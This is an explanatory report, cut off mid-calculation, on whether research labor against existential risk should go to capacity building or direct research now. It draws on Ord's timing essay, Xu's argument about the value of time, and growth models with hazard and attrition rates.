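# Why research labor against existential risk cannot be saved, and how it compounds instead

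## The timing question and the terms needed to discuss it

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It is a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes. In the other three, humanity survives without ever reaching technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects.

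Natural hazards account for little of the existential risk. Humans have survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so a natural extinction in the next hundred is unlikely. Bostrom attributes the great bulk of the foreseeable risk to human activity, especially possible breakthroughs in biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Typical estimates of the total risk this century range from 10 to 20 percent, though Bostrom warns that they rely heavily on subjective judgment.

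A danger from a new technology arrives on some date, even if nobody knows which. Research on how to introduce the technology safely has to come before the technology does. In this report, the *deadline* is the date after which further research can no longer reduce the risk. This is a simplification, since some late research might still help a little, but it captures why the timing of the work matters.

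*Direct research* is work meant to reduce the risk itself, such as developing a method for detecting when an AI system is deceiving its operators or studying how to stop a laboratory pathogen from spreading. *Capacity building* is recruiting, training, mentoring or building tools so that more or better research can happen later. The unit for both is the *researcher-hour*, one hour of work by someone able to reduce an existential risk.

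A planner, such as the head of a foundation or a single scientist with a career ahead of her, has to divide this year's researcher-hours between direct research and capacity building. If she knew the deadline was thirty years away, she could recruit and train people first, then switch to research while there was still time to finish it. She would skip most of the training if she knew she had only two years. But she doesn't know the deadline, and expert opinion may not settle it. For AI, the risk that dominates this literature, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even people with similar training who work in the same organization and see the same data often disagree widely about the timing. The planner therefore needs a division that works tolerably well across all the deadlines she cannot rule out.

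### Stocks, flows, hazards and lags

A *stock* is an amount that exists at a moment, like the logs in a woodshed on the first of November. A *flow* is an amount per unit of time, like the logs a household burns in a week. If 1,000 people each work 1,800 hours a year in a research field, the people are a stock, and the 1.8 million researcher-hours they supply each year are a flow.

The *hazard rate*, written *h*, is the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. An old boiler's hazard rate, for example, is the chance that it breaks down this winter, given that it got through the last one. *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Transformative AI here means AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific progress.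 If the hazard rate is constant over those five years, it is about 4.4 percent, because 0.956⁵ is roughly 0.8, the chance that transformative AI does not arrive in that time.

The rate need not stay constant. Ord's median date is 2038, which implies about 6.5 percent a year between 2031 and 2038. He also leaves a one in ten chance that the wait exceeds a century, which implies an average of less than 2 percent a year after 2038. A rise followed by a fall makes sense if the present methods either work fairly soon or turn out to lack something. Ord made a similar point in an interview summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), saying that if larger models have not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, the field may need new concepts.

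*Depreciation* is the loss of a stock's value over time. A car loses value every year, even if nobody drives it. A research field depreciates as people move to other jobs, skills become outdated, and old code stops running on new machines.

The *payback lag* is the time between an hour of capacity building and the first extra research it produces. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. That includes the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's schedule, and then another year or more for the book to reach readers.

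A long lag matters more when the hazard rate is high. With a 1 in 5 chance that the deadline falls within five years, the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value, which Ord does not regard as much of a discount. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose anywhere from 20 to 50 percent of its expected value, but would still be worth doing if it would otherwise have ten or a hundred times the impact of the alternative. A 50 percent loss corresponds to a hazard rate of about 13 percent a year, three times the rate implied by the book example.

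### What saving does for money

Someone who invests 100 units of money at a real return of 5 percent has 105 after one year. In the second year, the 105 earns 5 percent, bringing the total to 110.25. After *n* years the total is 100 × 1.05ⁿ, which is about 163 after ten years. Without compounding it would be 150, so the other 13 units are returns on earlier returns.

"Real" means after inflation, which makes a large difference over long periods. UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* reports that US inflation has averaged only 2.9 percent a year since 1900, yet one dollar in 1900 bought as much as 38 dollars buy today. Five percent is a reasonable figure for an illustration, if a little generous for a cautious saver. The financial news outlet Investment Officer reports from the same yearbook that US shares have returned 6.6 percent a year after inflation since 1900, bonds 1.6 percent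 and Treasury bills 0.5 percent. At those rates, 100 units become about 189, 117 and 105 in ten years. These are long-run averages from a country whose markets did well, and the yearbook's data also include permanent losses.

The saver's money grows, and she does not have to decide now what it will buy. In ten years the 163 units might pay for a virologist, a treaty lawyer or time on a computing cluster, and she can choose among them with ten more years of information. A thing is *storable* if its owner can leave it unused now and use it later in the same amount, less any cost of keeping it. Money in an account and firewood are both storable, though only the money grows.

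### Ord's 2014 essay

The discussion of when to spend labor on existential risk began with a short essay by Ord, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord identified five considerations, one in favor of waiting and four in favor of acting early.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what form a distant threat will take, how likely it is, and where work could reduce it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the most critical risk, or that she worked on the wrong part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or studying regulation might have been more useful. Her choice was not foolish, but it exposed her to bad luck that she would have avoided by starting later. So, other things being equal, an hour of work on the risk is worth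 more the later it is done.

A donor can avoid this difficulty by saving money until the threat is easier to see, but a researcher cannot save her hours, because they pass whether or not she works.

Ord's first reason to act early is course setting. If a community is building the wrong expertise, such as specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, more effort is wasted each year until it notices. Ord counted his own essay as course setting.

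The second is self-improvement. A student who plans to get a degree should get it early in her career, when she has the most years left to use it. Organizations can also improve themselves by becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse. Ord restricts the category to improvements that last and need little upkeep. Starting early has much less of an advantage when a skill goes out of date in two years or staff must constantly relearn a procedure.

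The third reason is growth, meaning labor that increases the labor available later. In Ord's simplest case, someone works an hour, invests the pay at a few percent, and hires twice as much labor two or three decades later. Movement building, in which people recruit others, some of whom recruit in turn, might grow at double-digit rates until the most easily reached people have joined. Ord thought an early hour spent this way "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. Compounding alone, at 20 percent a year, would take about 25 years to produce a hundredfold increase. A recruiter who brings in one full-time researcher with a few days' effort would reach it much sooner, so the claim depends on how easily people join as well as on how long the growth lasts.

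Ord saw limits to the growth argument. Fast growth can change a movement's core values or make it more likely to fall apart. And once a movement reaches its plateau, early growth no longer compounds. It resembles a single improvement, such as an organization permanently increasing the amount it can raise from $10,000 to $1,000,000 a year.

Serial depth favors early *direct research*, while the other three considerations favor early preparation. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If a safety problem requires a long chain of discoveries, each resting on the one before, a large workforce that starts late cannot make up the time by working in parallel. Ord was least certain about this consideration. Examples in the business literature suggested a head start of at most a couple of years, and Ord could not say how to weigh that against the danger of picking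 the wrong problem.

Ord concluded from these five that, in the decade after 2014, people concerned with existential risk should lean toward course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. General-purpose resources such as money, political influence and committed advocates are well suited to the early period because people can use them for whatever the last steps turn out to be. Ord did allow for some early direct research. It can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, and give the movement something concrete to point to, without which it has trouble raising funds or keeping members. In each case, though, the early research is valuable because it helps later work.

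Ord also guessed that specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later, while labor used early for growth, or to find a better direction, might produce ten times as much value. The essay does not give a common baseline for the two figures. If both are measured against an hour of later direct research, the best and worst uses of an hour today differ by a factor of a hundred. Ord called the numbers "quite plausible", offered them without a model or data, and asked for quantitative work to follow. They are best read as a claim that timing can change the value of labor by orders of magnitude.

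The schedule also depended on a date that Ord took from a survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Müller and Bostrom had asked AI experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent thought this was 50 percent likely by 2040, and the median among a group of leading AI researchers was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The same respondents' median year for a 10 percent chance was 2022, so even in 2014 an early deadline was a real possibility.

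Some forecasters now expect a far shorter wait. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

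The argument depends heavily on the date. Growth of 20 percent a year multiplies a workforce by about 95 over the 25 years that Ord had in mind in 2014, by 9 over the 12 years to his present median of 2038, and by 1.2 over a single year. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when the threat is close enough to examine. So on Ord's own reasoning, a planner who accepts the November forecast should put most of her hours into direct research, while one who accepts the 2038 median still has reason to recruit and train.

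A donor can set money aside, let it grow and decide later how to use it. Neither planner can do this with labor, because this year's hours have to be used this year. But each can put some of those hours into recruiting someone, learning a skill or building software that may still be useful when the threat is clearer. Can such investments preserve labor and make it grow, as a bank account does for money?

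## Why a researcher-hour cannot be stored

A researcher-hour would be storable if leaving it unused this year made one more hour available in a later year, minus any loss in storage. Recruiting and training can enlarge the workforce, but no arrangement can save an unused hour for later. Similarly, a hotel room left empty on Tuesday does not give the hotel an extra room to let on Wednesday.

The economist Philip Wicksteed pointed out in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* that when people can store a commodity, its later uses affect what they will pay for it now, and that this cannot happen with goods that perish quickly. A merchant who expects a bad harvest can buy wheat and hold it, but nobody can buy researcher-hours in 2026 and hold them for 2036.

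### The argument and its premises

The case against leaving researchers idle has three premises:

1. Labor is a flow. Each hour belongs to a date, and someone either works it then or does not.
2. An idle hour leaves nothing behind that adds to the hours available later.
3. The hours worked in a later year cannot exceed what the people alive and trained in that year can supply.

If all three hold, postponing work lowers the total labor done before the deadline.

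A donor with 100 units of money earning 5 percent a year has one limit covering all years. If she spends *c*₀ now, *c*₁ next year and so on, then *c*₀ + *c*₁/1.05 + *c*₂/1.05² + … cannot exceed 100, so spending less now leaves more for later. A research field, by contrast, has a separate limit for each year. The hours worked in year *t* cannot exceed *L*ₜ × *m*, where *L*ₜ is the number of trained researchers that year and *m* is the most hours each can work. This year's hours do not appear in next year's limit, so working fewer hours now does not raise the number that can be worked next year.

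Suppose the deadline is ten years away and 1,000 researchers can each work 1,800 hours a year, for a total of 18 million hours. If they sit idle for the first two years, the total falls to 14.4 million. To catch up, each would have to work 2,250 hours a year for the remaining eight. But if they can keep that up for eight years, they could probably have kept it up for ten, and the total would have been 22.5 million.

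Moving working hours from one day to another doesn't store them, though people do move them. *Intertemporal Labor Supply and Human Capital Accumulation* (Imai and Keane, 2004) estimated that workers are much more willing to shift hours between periods than conventional estimates had suggested. But a researcher who takes Monday off and works on Saturday instead is using Saturday hours that she would otherwise have spent gardening. She could have given up the gardening without taking Monday off.

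An idle hour saves no labor for later, and it may leave a worker with a lower future wage than if she had worked. In the model Keane (2014) uses to study taxes in *Life-Cycle Labor Supply with Human Capital*, a worker's wage is *w*₁(1 + *α* × hours worked so far), where *w*₁ is her starting wage and *α* measures how much she learns from an hour on the job. Each hour of work therefore raises her wage by *αw*₁ in every later period. She carries only savings and experience from one period to the next, and an idle hour adds to neither.

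The limit on later hours can rise. A field with 1,000 researchers today may have 5,000 in 2036, and a planner who expects this may reasonably think that this year's hours matter less. But leaving today's researchers idle does nothing to bring in the extra 4,000. If that growth depends on recruiting and training, someone has to spend hours on both.

The conclusion also assumes that people would have worked the later hours anyway. If half the researchers of 2036 would otherwise have no funding, a donor who has saved money can fund their work, but a researcher who spent the earlier years idle and saved no money cannot.

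Early hours may still be worth little. If Ord is right that specific research may lose nine tenths of its value by being done early, a donor who can fund it now or later does better to wait. A researcher who stays idle now loses the remaining tenth and gains nothing, since she would have worked the later hour anyway. Nearsightedness therefore justifies looking for a better use of this year's labor, but not leaving it unused.

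### Four apparent ways to save labor

**Resting now to work harder later.** The benefits of rest last after it ends, and psychologists have tried to measure for how long. *Effectiveness of the mobile application Holidaily in reducing work-related rumination*, a trial of an app for people returning from vacation, summarizes the evidence in its introduction. The first meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) found that the gains in life satisfaction and physical health faded within two to four weeks of returning to work. Another, covering 13 observational studies, found no remaining benefit to well-being in the second week.

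A newer meta-analysis by the psychologist Ryan Grant and two colleagues challenges these findings. It found that a vacation improves well-being and performance for an average of 43 days, according to UNC Charlotte's *Ryan Grant explains how vacation time impacts employee well-being* (2026). Longer vacations bring larger benefits, as the University of Georgia's *Vacations are good for employee well-being, and the effects are long lasting* explains, but people can also suffer a steeper drop when they return.

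Even 43 days is too short to help a planner who thinks in years. A two-week vacation takes up ten working days, and there are about 31 working days in 43 days. To come out ahead, a researcher would have to get about a third more done on each of those 31 days than she would have without the break. Someone close to exhaustion might manage this, and overwork can certainly lose a field more hours than it adds. But a normal working year of 1,800 hours already leaves room for vacations, and nobody can rest through 2027 and then do twice the work in 2032.

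A programmer who wants to reduce existential risk can take a well-paid job, invest part of her salary and hire researchers in ten years. She has stored money, which she can turn back into labor only if researchers are available to hire then.

Suppose the field then has 1,000 trained researchers, all employed, and a newcomer needs four years of training. If the deadline is a year away, the funder's money will mostly raise salaries or move people between employers. It may still improve the work, such as by moving someone from a poor project to a good one, but it will not increase the number of trained researchers.

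A donor who waited until a threat was plain to everybody could hire researchers from other fields, but their hours are usually worth less. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work fell steeply the further researchers moved from their earlier work. This penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when an outside shock, such as COVID-19, pushed or pulled people into new areas, which is the kind of surge the donor would be paying for.

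Recruiting young people does not avoid the problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply to PhD programs outside their earlier discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions, and that those who enroll are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. It also offers suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three quarters of the admissions disadvantage. If so, an established field can absorb newcomers more easily than one that hardly exists, and a donor who arrives late with a lot of money depends on people who joined years before.

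Money might one day buy AI labor instead of human labor, which would loosen the limit on hiring. The programmer would still have only her pay, because her own hours would be gone.

Finishing research early preserves the result but not the choice of what to work on. A proof completed in 2026 will still be valid in 2036, and research often keeps better than money because inflation doesn't affect it. But if a different problem needs solving in 2036, the hours spent on the proof can't be redirected to it.

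If a researcher spends a year on detecting deception in one kind of AI system and developers then switch to another, she may be able to reuse part of the method, but she cannot get the year back to spend on the new system. Ord adds that people may later build tools that would have made the same work easier. Doing the work now avoids losing the year to idleness, but the researcher takes on the whole risk of having chosen badly. Work on results with many uses, such as software and datasets, carries less of this risk.

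A researcher can postpone one topic without wasting any hours by working on another in the meantime. Suppose she plans to study how to supervise very capable AI systems this year and to test current systems next year. Swapping the two is often sensible, because by next year she will know more about what the capable systems look like. The supervision work then gets some of the benefit that a donor gets from waiting.

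The swap changes the order of her work but not the total, which is still two years of labor. It also depends on her having something else worth doing first that suffers less from being done early. Ord's advice to recruit and train first and leave most specific research until later applies the same swap to a whole movement.

Changing topics can also reduce the value of a researcher's work. Hill and colleagues found this pivot penalty across fields, career stages and funding arrangements, so a planner cannot count on experienced or well-funded people to escape it. The penalty is smallest when the new topic is close to the old one. Someone who goes from testing AI systems to supervising them may lose little, while a virologist who does AI research for five years before returning to virology would probably lose a good deal in both moves.

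### Why a late surge cannot replace a long sequence

If a planner can hire enough trained people just before the deadline, she might match the total hours that an earlier start would have given her. This would be enough for some problems, but it fails when one step has to wait for the result of another, a property Ord called serial depth.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains why research does not scale like ordinary production. A firm with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

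Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of extra engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that people can use at once with their existing methods for dividing and coordinating it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also treats the need to do some steps in sequence as a real constraint on AI research, along with the speed of physical hardware.

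To see how this affects a late surge, suppose a safety problem has four steps, each depending on the one before. Each step takes 40 researcher-years of work and at least two calendar years, because experiments take time to run and people need time to digest the results. With *L* researchers, a step takes 40/*L* years or two years, whichever is longer.

| Plan, with a deadline in eight years | Researcher-years | Steps finished |
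|---|---|---|
| 20 people start now | 160 | 4 |
| 80 people start in year six | 160 | 1 |

Both plans use the same amount of labor. If the four steps were independent, the 80 people could divide into four groups of 20 and finish everything in two years. But each step depends on the one before it, so the late starters complete only the first before time runs out, even with 800 people.

Waiting can also shorten the steps. Trammell notes that better tools might eventually let engineers redesign and rebuild the factory much faster. If these tools cut the minimum from two years to six months, the 80 late starters would finish all four steps just in time. A planner who relies on this is betting that somebody else will build the tools by year six.

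It is hard to say how often real problems have this shape. Trammell thinks a lack of research effort has held back technological development more often than the difficulty of using more effort at once. In a small field with many separate questions, another researcher can usually find something useful to do. Serial depth matters most when people try to expand a field very suddenly, as a planner who leaves everything to the last two years would have to.

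### Xu's argument that a freed hour reappears later

The strongest apparent counterexample is in *Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think*, by the AI alignment researcher Mark Xu. Xu argues that someone early in her career who saves an hour, say by paying for a cleaner, should value it at what she will earn at the end of her career rather than what she earns today.

Xu's example is a trader who earns $100 an hour. After 20,000 more hours of work, about ten years, she expects to earn $1,000 an hour. If she frees an hour now and works it, she will reach every later level of experience an hour sooner and finish with one more hour of experience. Ignoring interest, the freed hour adds $1,000 to her lifetime earnings, so she should be willing to pay up to $1,000 for it, even though she would earn back only $100 of it that day.

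Let *w*(*n*) be the value of an hour's work by someone with *n* hours of experience. If that person has *n* hours now and will finish with *N*, their future output is the area under the curve *w* between *n* and *N*. One more hour of work moves the end of the career from *N* to *N* + 1 and adds a strip of height *w*(*N*) to that area.

The trader earns the $1,000 over the course of the ten years, though this looks very much like storage with interest, where she puts in an hour worth $100 and takes out an hour worth $1,000 ten years later. She works the freed hour today, for $100. After that, she does each of her next 20,000 hours of work with one more hour of experience. If her pay rises steadily, the extra experience adds 4.5 cents to each of those hours, or $900 in total.

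The price she should pay depends on when the payments arrive. Xu estimates that the freed hour is worth about $500 today at 7 percent interest, but that estimate treats the whole $1,000 as arriving in ten years. Since $100 comes at once and the rest at about $90 a year, the figure should be nearer $750.

Keane's model gives the same result in a different way. An hour of work is worth the wage plus the value of the experience gained. Without taxes or interest, the experience is worth *αw*₁ for each hour the worker has left to work. For the trader, *αw*₁ is 4.5 cents. An hour at the start of the ten years is worth $100 in pay and $900 in experience, an hour halfway through is worth $550 and $450, and an hour at the end is worth $1,000 in pay and nothing in experience, so the total is always $1,000. When Imai and Keane estimated their own model, they similarly found that wages rose with age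 while the full value of an hour stayed relatively flat.

So Xu is right that a beginner's hour can be worth far more than her present wage, but if the beginner leaves it idle, as she would leave money in an account, she gets neither the $100 nor the $900. Xu draws the same conclusion about longer interruptions. Someone who burns out for one year of a 40-year career in effect loses the final year, when she would have had 39 years of experience.

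A deadline changes the calculation. Xu supposed that transformative AI would arrive around 2055, well after Ord's current median estimate of 2038, and that most of the valuable alignment research would happen in the decade before that arrival. On these assumptions, a researcher who frees a year today will enter that decade with an extra year of experience, but will still have only ten years to work in it.

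Let *n*₀ be her experience when the final period begins and *N* her experience when it ends. Her useful output is the area under *w* between *n*₀ and *N*. An hour freed before the period moves both ends along by one, to *n*₀ + 1 and *N* + 1. She gains a strip of height *w*(*N*) at the top and loses one of height *w*(*n*₀) at the bottom, so the freed hour adds

*w*(*N*) − *w*(*n*₀).

Suppose a researcher's output follows the trader's curve, and only the last five of her ten years count. She enters those five years with 10,000 hours of experience, when an hour of her work is worth $550, and leaves with 20,000, when an hour is worth $1,000. An hour freed before this period adds $450, the difference between the two values. Counting the gain hour by hour gives the same sum, because she works 10,000 hours in the period and each is worth 4.5 cents more.

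If she could store the hour, she would have 10,001 hours to work in the final period instead of 10,000, and the extra hour would add $1,000. The missing $550 is *w*(*n*₀), the value of the hour of work that is never added to the final period. An hour she frees during that period would add the full $1,000, which is why Xu thinks saving time in those years is very valuable.

The gain from an early hour also disappears if she has stopped improving. If her output levels off at $550 before the final period begins, *w*(*N*) equals *w*(*n*₀) and the freed hour adds nothing, whereas a stored hour would still be worth $550.

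Academic careers suggest that this can happen. In *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, the number of papers per professor rises sharply between the ages of 28 and 40, more slowly until about 50, and then holds steady among those who remain active. Paper counts are a crude measure of skill, and the study compares professors of different ages rather than following the same people over time. Still, on this curve, an extra hour of practice now helps a researcher who will be 30 when the final period begins much more than one who will be 50.

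An hour of work builds skill, but that skill is worth only as much as the work a person still has time to do with it, so a short deadline lowers its value at any age. If the beginner on the trader's curve has one year left, and that year counts in full, an hour freed today is worth $100 for the work itself and $90 for the improvement in the 2,000 hours that follow. If she had ten such years left, the improvement would be worth $900.

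## When labor spent now counts as an investment

An hour spent training a student cannot be recovered. It is an investment only if the student later does research that she would not have done otherwise, and does it in time to help reduce the risk.

The *return* on capacity building is the number of extra useful researcher-hours it produces before the deadline, divided by the hours given up to produce them. If a scientist gives up 100 hours of her own research to mentor someone, and the mentoring leads to 150 extra hours of equally good research, the return is 1.5. If it leads to only 60, she would have done more by continuing her own research.

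"Useful" adjusts for who does the work and when. A beginner's hour may be worth less than her mentor's, and an hour in 2036 may be worth more or less than an hour today. Nearsightedness makes later hours more valuable, but Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so an hour of *direct research* today may achieve more. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late. If an hour today is worth 1.5 later ones, a project has to return more than 1.5 later hours for each hour it uses.

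### Four conditions

Capacity building counts as an investment when it meets four conditions:

1. It produces a measurable gain that would not have happened anyway.
2. Its payback lag is shorter than the time likely to be left.
3. The capacity depreciates slowly.
4. People can redirect the capacity if a different problem turns out to matter.

If a fellowship trains 20 researchers and 15 of them would have joined the field without it, it has added five, so its *counterfactual share* is a quarter. Nobody can observe what the researchers would have done otherwise, so any figure for this share is an estimate, and the people running the fellowship have a reason to guess high.

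The lag matters because capacity that arrives too late is worth nothing. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest credible timelines, many research investments and institutional preparations would not mature soon enough to be useful. Depreciation determines how long the benefits last, so a trainee who stays in the field for ten years contributes far more than one who leaves after two.

Redirection matters most for slow projects, because the world has time to change before they produce results. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote *Broad Timelines* there were no large language models, and that by 2035 different companies may lead the field. A researcher who has learned to design careful experiments can apply that skill to a new kind of AI system, but detailed knowledge of one company's present models will probably be useless by then.

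### When the planner knows the deadline

How long should a field keep building capacity before it turns to research? The simplest case has a known deadline and no payback lag. If all *L* researchers do capacity building, the workforce grows at rate *g*. If they all do direct research, nobody joins. Whatever they do, a share *d* leaves each year. With a fraction *u* of the labor going to capacity building, the workforce changes at the rate

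d*L*/d*t* = (*gu* − *d*)*L*,

and the field does (1 − *u*)*L* researcher-years of direct research a year. The planner wants as much direct research as possible before the deadline.

Suppose first that nobody leaves. One researcher-year of building produces *g* new researchers. With *s* years left, each of them can do *s* years of research, so the year of building yields *gs* researcher-years, compared with one from a year of direct research. Building yields more research as long as *gs* is greater than 1, so the planner should stop building 1/*g* years before the deadline, or five years if *g* is 0.2.

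With 20 years to go, a field that spends 15 years growing and then five doing research can produce about 100 researcher-years for every researcher it started with, compared with 20 if it does research throughout.

Attrition lowers the value of a recruit, because she may leave before the deadline. Over *s* years she does on average (1 − *e*^(−*ds*))/*d* years of research. Building stops being worthwhile when *g* times this amount equals 1, which happens

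*s* = −ln(1 − *d*/*g*)/*d*

years before the deadline. With *g* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, this is 6.9 years instead of five.

The earlier stopping date is a small change compared with the loss of output. Over 20 years, the field that builds first now produces 18.5 researcher-years per original researcher instead of 100, compared with 8.6 for the field that only does research. With ten years to go, the figures are 6.8 and 6.3, so a planner who ignored capacity building would lose only about 7 percent. If *d* is at least as large as *g*, building is never worthwhile, because a recruit stays for 1/*d* years on average and a year of building therefore cannot return more than *g*/*d* years of research.

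Biologists use the same formula for wasps. *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* derives it for a colony in which only the young queens survive past the end of the summer. The colony can raise workers, or it can raise queens and males, which produce the next generation. Workers gather food, which helps the colony raise more of both groups. The best strategy is to raise only workers until a critical date and only queens and males afterwards. Workers correspond to researchers, their death rate to attrition, and the queens and males to finished research.

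The wasp version assumes that queens and males do not die before the season ends, just as the research version assumes that findings never go out of date. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* relaxes this assumption. If queens and males die at about the same rate as workers, the switch comes 1/*g* before the end, as if nobody died. The same holds for a research field whose findings lose relevance at 10 percent a year while 10 percent of its people leave. It should stop building five years before the deadline rather than 6.9, because research done early would also lose value before the deadline.

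A planner who took Ord's median of 2038 as certain and accepted these values of *g* and *d* would do nothing but capacity building until 2031. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, her field would have done no direct research.

### When the deadline could come in any year

Suppose the planner knows only the hazard rate *h*, and that it never changes. A researcher doing direct research continues until she leaves or the deadline arrives. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−(*h* + *d*)*t*). Adding this up over all future years gives 1/(*h* + *d*), the expected number of years of useful research from her.

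A researcher-year of building produces *g* such people, worth *g*/(*h* + *d*) researcher-years. A year of direct research is still worth one. So building is better only if

*g* > *h* + *d*.

The formula compares growth with costs, as one would for an investment. The workforce has to grow faster than the combined rate at which people leave and time runs out.

With *g* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, building is the better choice if *h* is below 0.1. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.045, well below that threshold. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development at perhaps 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. Those figures imply a rate of 0.12 to 0.14, which makes direct research the better choice. Ord and Greenblatt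 are not forecasting quite the same event, but their estimates show how two planners can agree about recruitment and attrition and still reach opposite conclusions.

Whether uncertainty about the date should make people switch to research earlier depends on how much weight they give to bad outcomes. In *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007) found that an earlier switch is better for insect colonies when the length of the season varies from year to year. But they judged each strategy by the geometric mean of its results across years, which gives low results heavy weight, because a very bad year can nearly wipe out a whole line of colonies. A planner who wants the largest expected amount of research has no such reason to switch earlier, although one who would regard an early deadline with no research done as a catastrophe might.

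### Why the simple model postpones research forever

If *g* is greater than *h* + *d*, the constant-hazard model has a problem, because it implies that a planner should keep building forever. If she reaches next year, she will face the same hazard as she does now, so if building is better today, it will be better then and every year after.

Suppose she builds for *τ* years and then switches to research. For each researcher she starts with, she can expect

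*e*^((*g* − *h* − *d*)*τ*)/(*h* + *d*)

researcher-years of direct research. This keeps rising as *τ* gets longer, so whatever date she picks, a later one would be better. But if she never switches, she gets no research at all. The model has no best plan.

With *g* = 0.2, *d* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.05, switching immediately gives 6.7 researcher-years, switching after ten years gives 11, and switching after a century gives about 990. The last figure depends entirely on the 0.7 percent chance that the deadline is more than a century away, in which case 1,000 researchers will have become 22 million. No field could find that many people able to reduce an existential risk, or give them all useful work.

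Economists know this difficulty from theories of saving. Tjalling Koopmans called a closely related problem "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge." Pavel Potužák explains that when interest can compound without limit, the best plan may be to postpone all income to infinity. To prevent this, the value of extra consumption has to become extremely high when people consume almost nothing today, or fall to zero when they consume an enormous amount later. A model of research labor needs a similar limit.

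One possibility is that the field can never grow beyond a certain size, say 5,000 people. If it starts with 1,000 and the rates are the same as before, the planner builds the field for 16 years until she reaches the cap. After that, she uses half the labor to replace people who leave and the other half for direct research. The expected total is about 22,000 researcher-years, compared with 10,000 if she had kept the field at 1,000 people from the start.

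*Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) reaches a similar result for an economy with limited resources. A very patient policymaker invests until capital reaches its maximum in finite time, after which consumption is steady. An extremely impatient policymaker stops investing altogether. A high hazard rate has much the same effect as impatience, since both make later benefits count for less.

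The cap gives the planner a date to stop building, but her plan is still extreme. There is a 55 percent chance that the deadline arrives during the 16 years of building, before anyone does any direct research.

Diminishing returns to research lead to a more sensible division. Researchers usually learn more from the first hour of work on a neglected question than from the thousandth. Suppose each doubling of a year's research adds the same amount of value, so that its value is the logarithm of (1 − *u*)*L*.

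If the planner moves a small share *ε* of the workforce from research to building, this year's value falls by *ε*/(1 − *u*). The workforce then becomes larger by a proportion *gε*, which adds *gε* to the value of each later year until the deadline. The expected wait is 1/*h* years, so the total gain is *gε*/*h*. The gain and the loss are equal when

1 − *u* = *h*/*g*.

If *g* is 0.2, direct research should therefore get a quarter of the labor when *h* is 0.05, half when *h* is 0.1, and all of it when *h* is 0.2 or more. The attrition rate doesn't affect these shares, because it shrinks a larger workforce and a smaller one by the same proportion. It still determines whether the field grows or shrinks.

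The logarithm is only a convenient assumption, and it is too extreme near zero, where a year with no research counts as infinitely bad. But any planner who thinks the first few researchers on a problem matter more than the next few hundred has a reason to do both kinds of work at once.

Real insect colonies often mix their efforts too. *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* says they follow the abrupt switch closely, but Mitesser and colleagues cite wasps, bumble bees and other bees that change over gradually. In their model, moderate variation in season length did not explain the gradual change. They suggest that it may come from growth that slows as the colony gets larger, or from conflict between the queen and the workers.

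### A mentoring project

In the growth models, every hour of capacity building is alike, but a planner usually has to judge one project at a time, each with its own lag and chance of failure.

Suppose a project uses 1,000 hours of experienced researchers' time to train one newcomer. After a year, she spends 1,600 hours a year on research. There is a 30 percent chance that she would not have entered the field without the project, so it adds an expected 480 hours of research a year. These numbers are illustrative, as is the assumed attrition rate of 0.1.

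The first extra hours come after one year, provided that she has not left and the deadline has not arrived. The chance of this is *e*^(−(*h* + *d*)). From then on, the project can be expected to go on producing for 1/(*h* + *d*) years. Its value in researcher-hours is

480 × *e*^(−(*h* + *d*))/(*h* + *d*).

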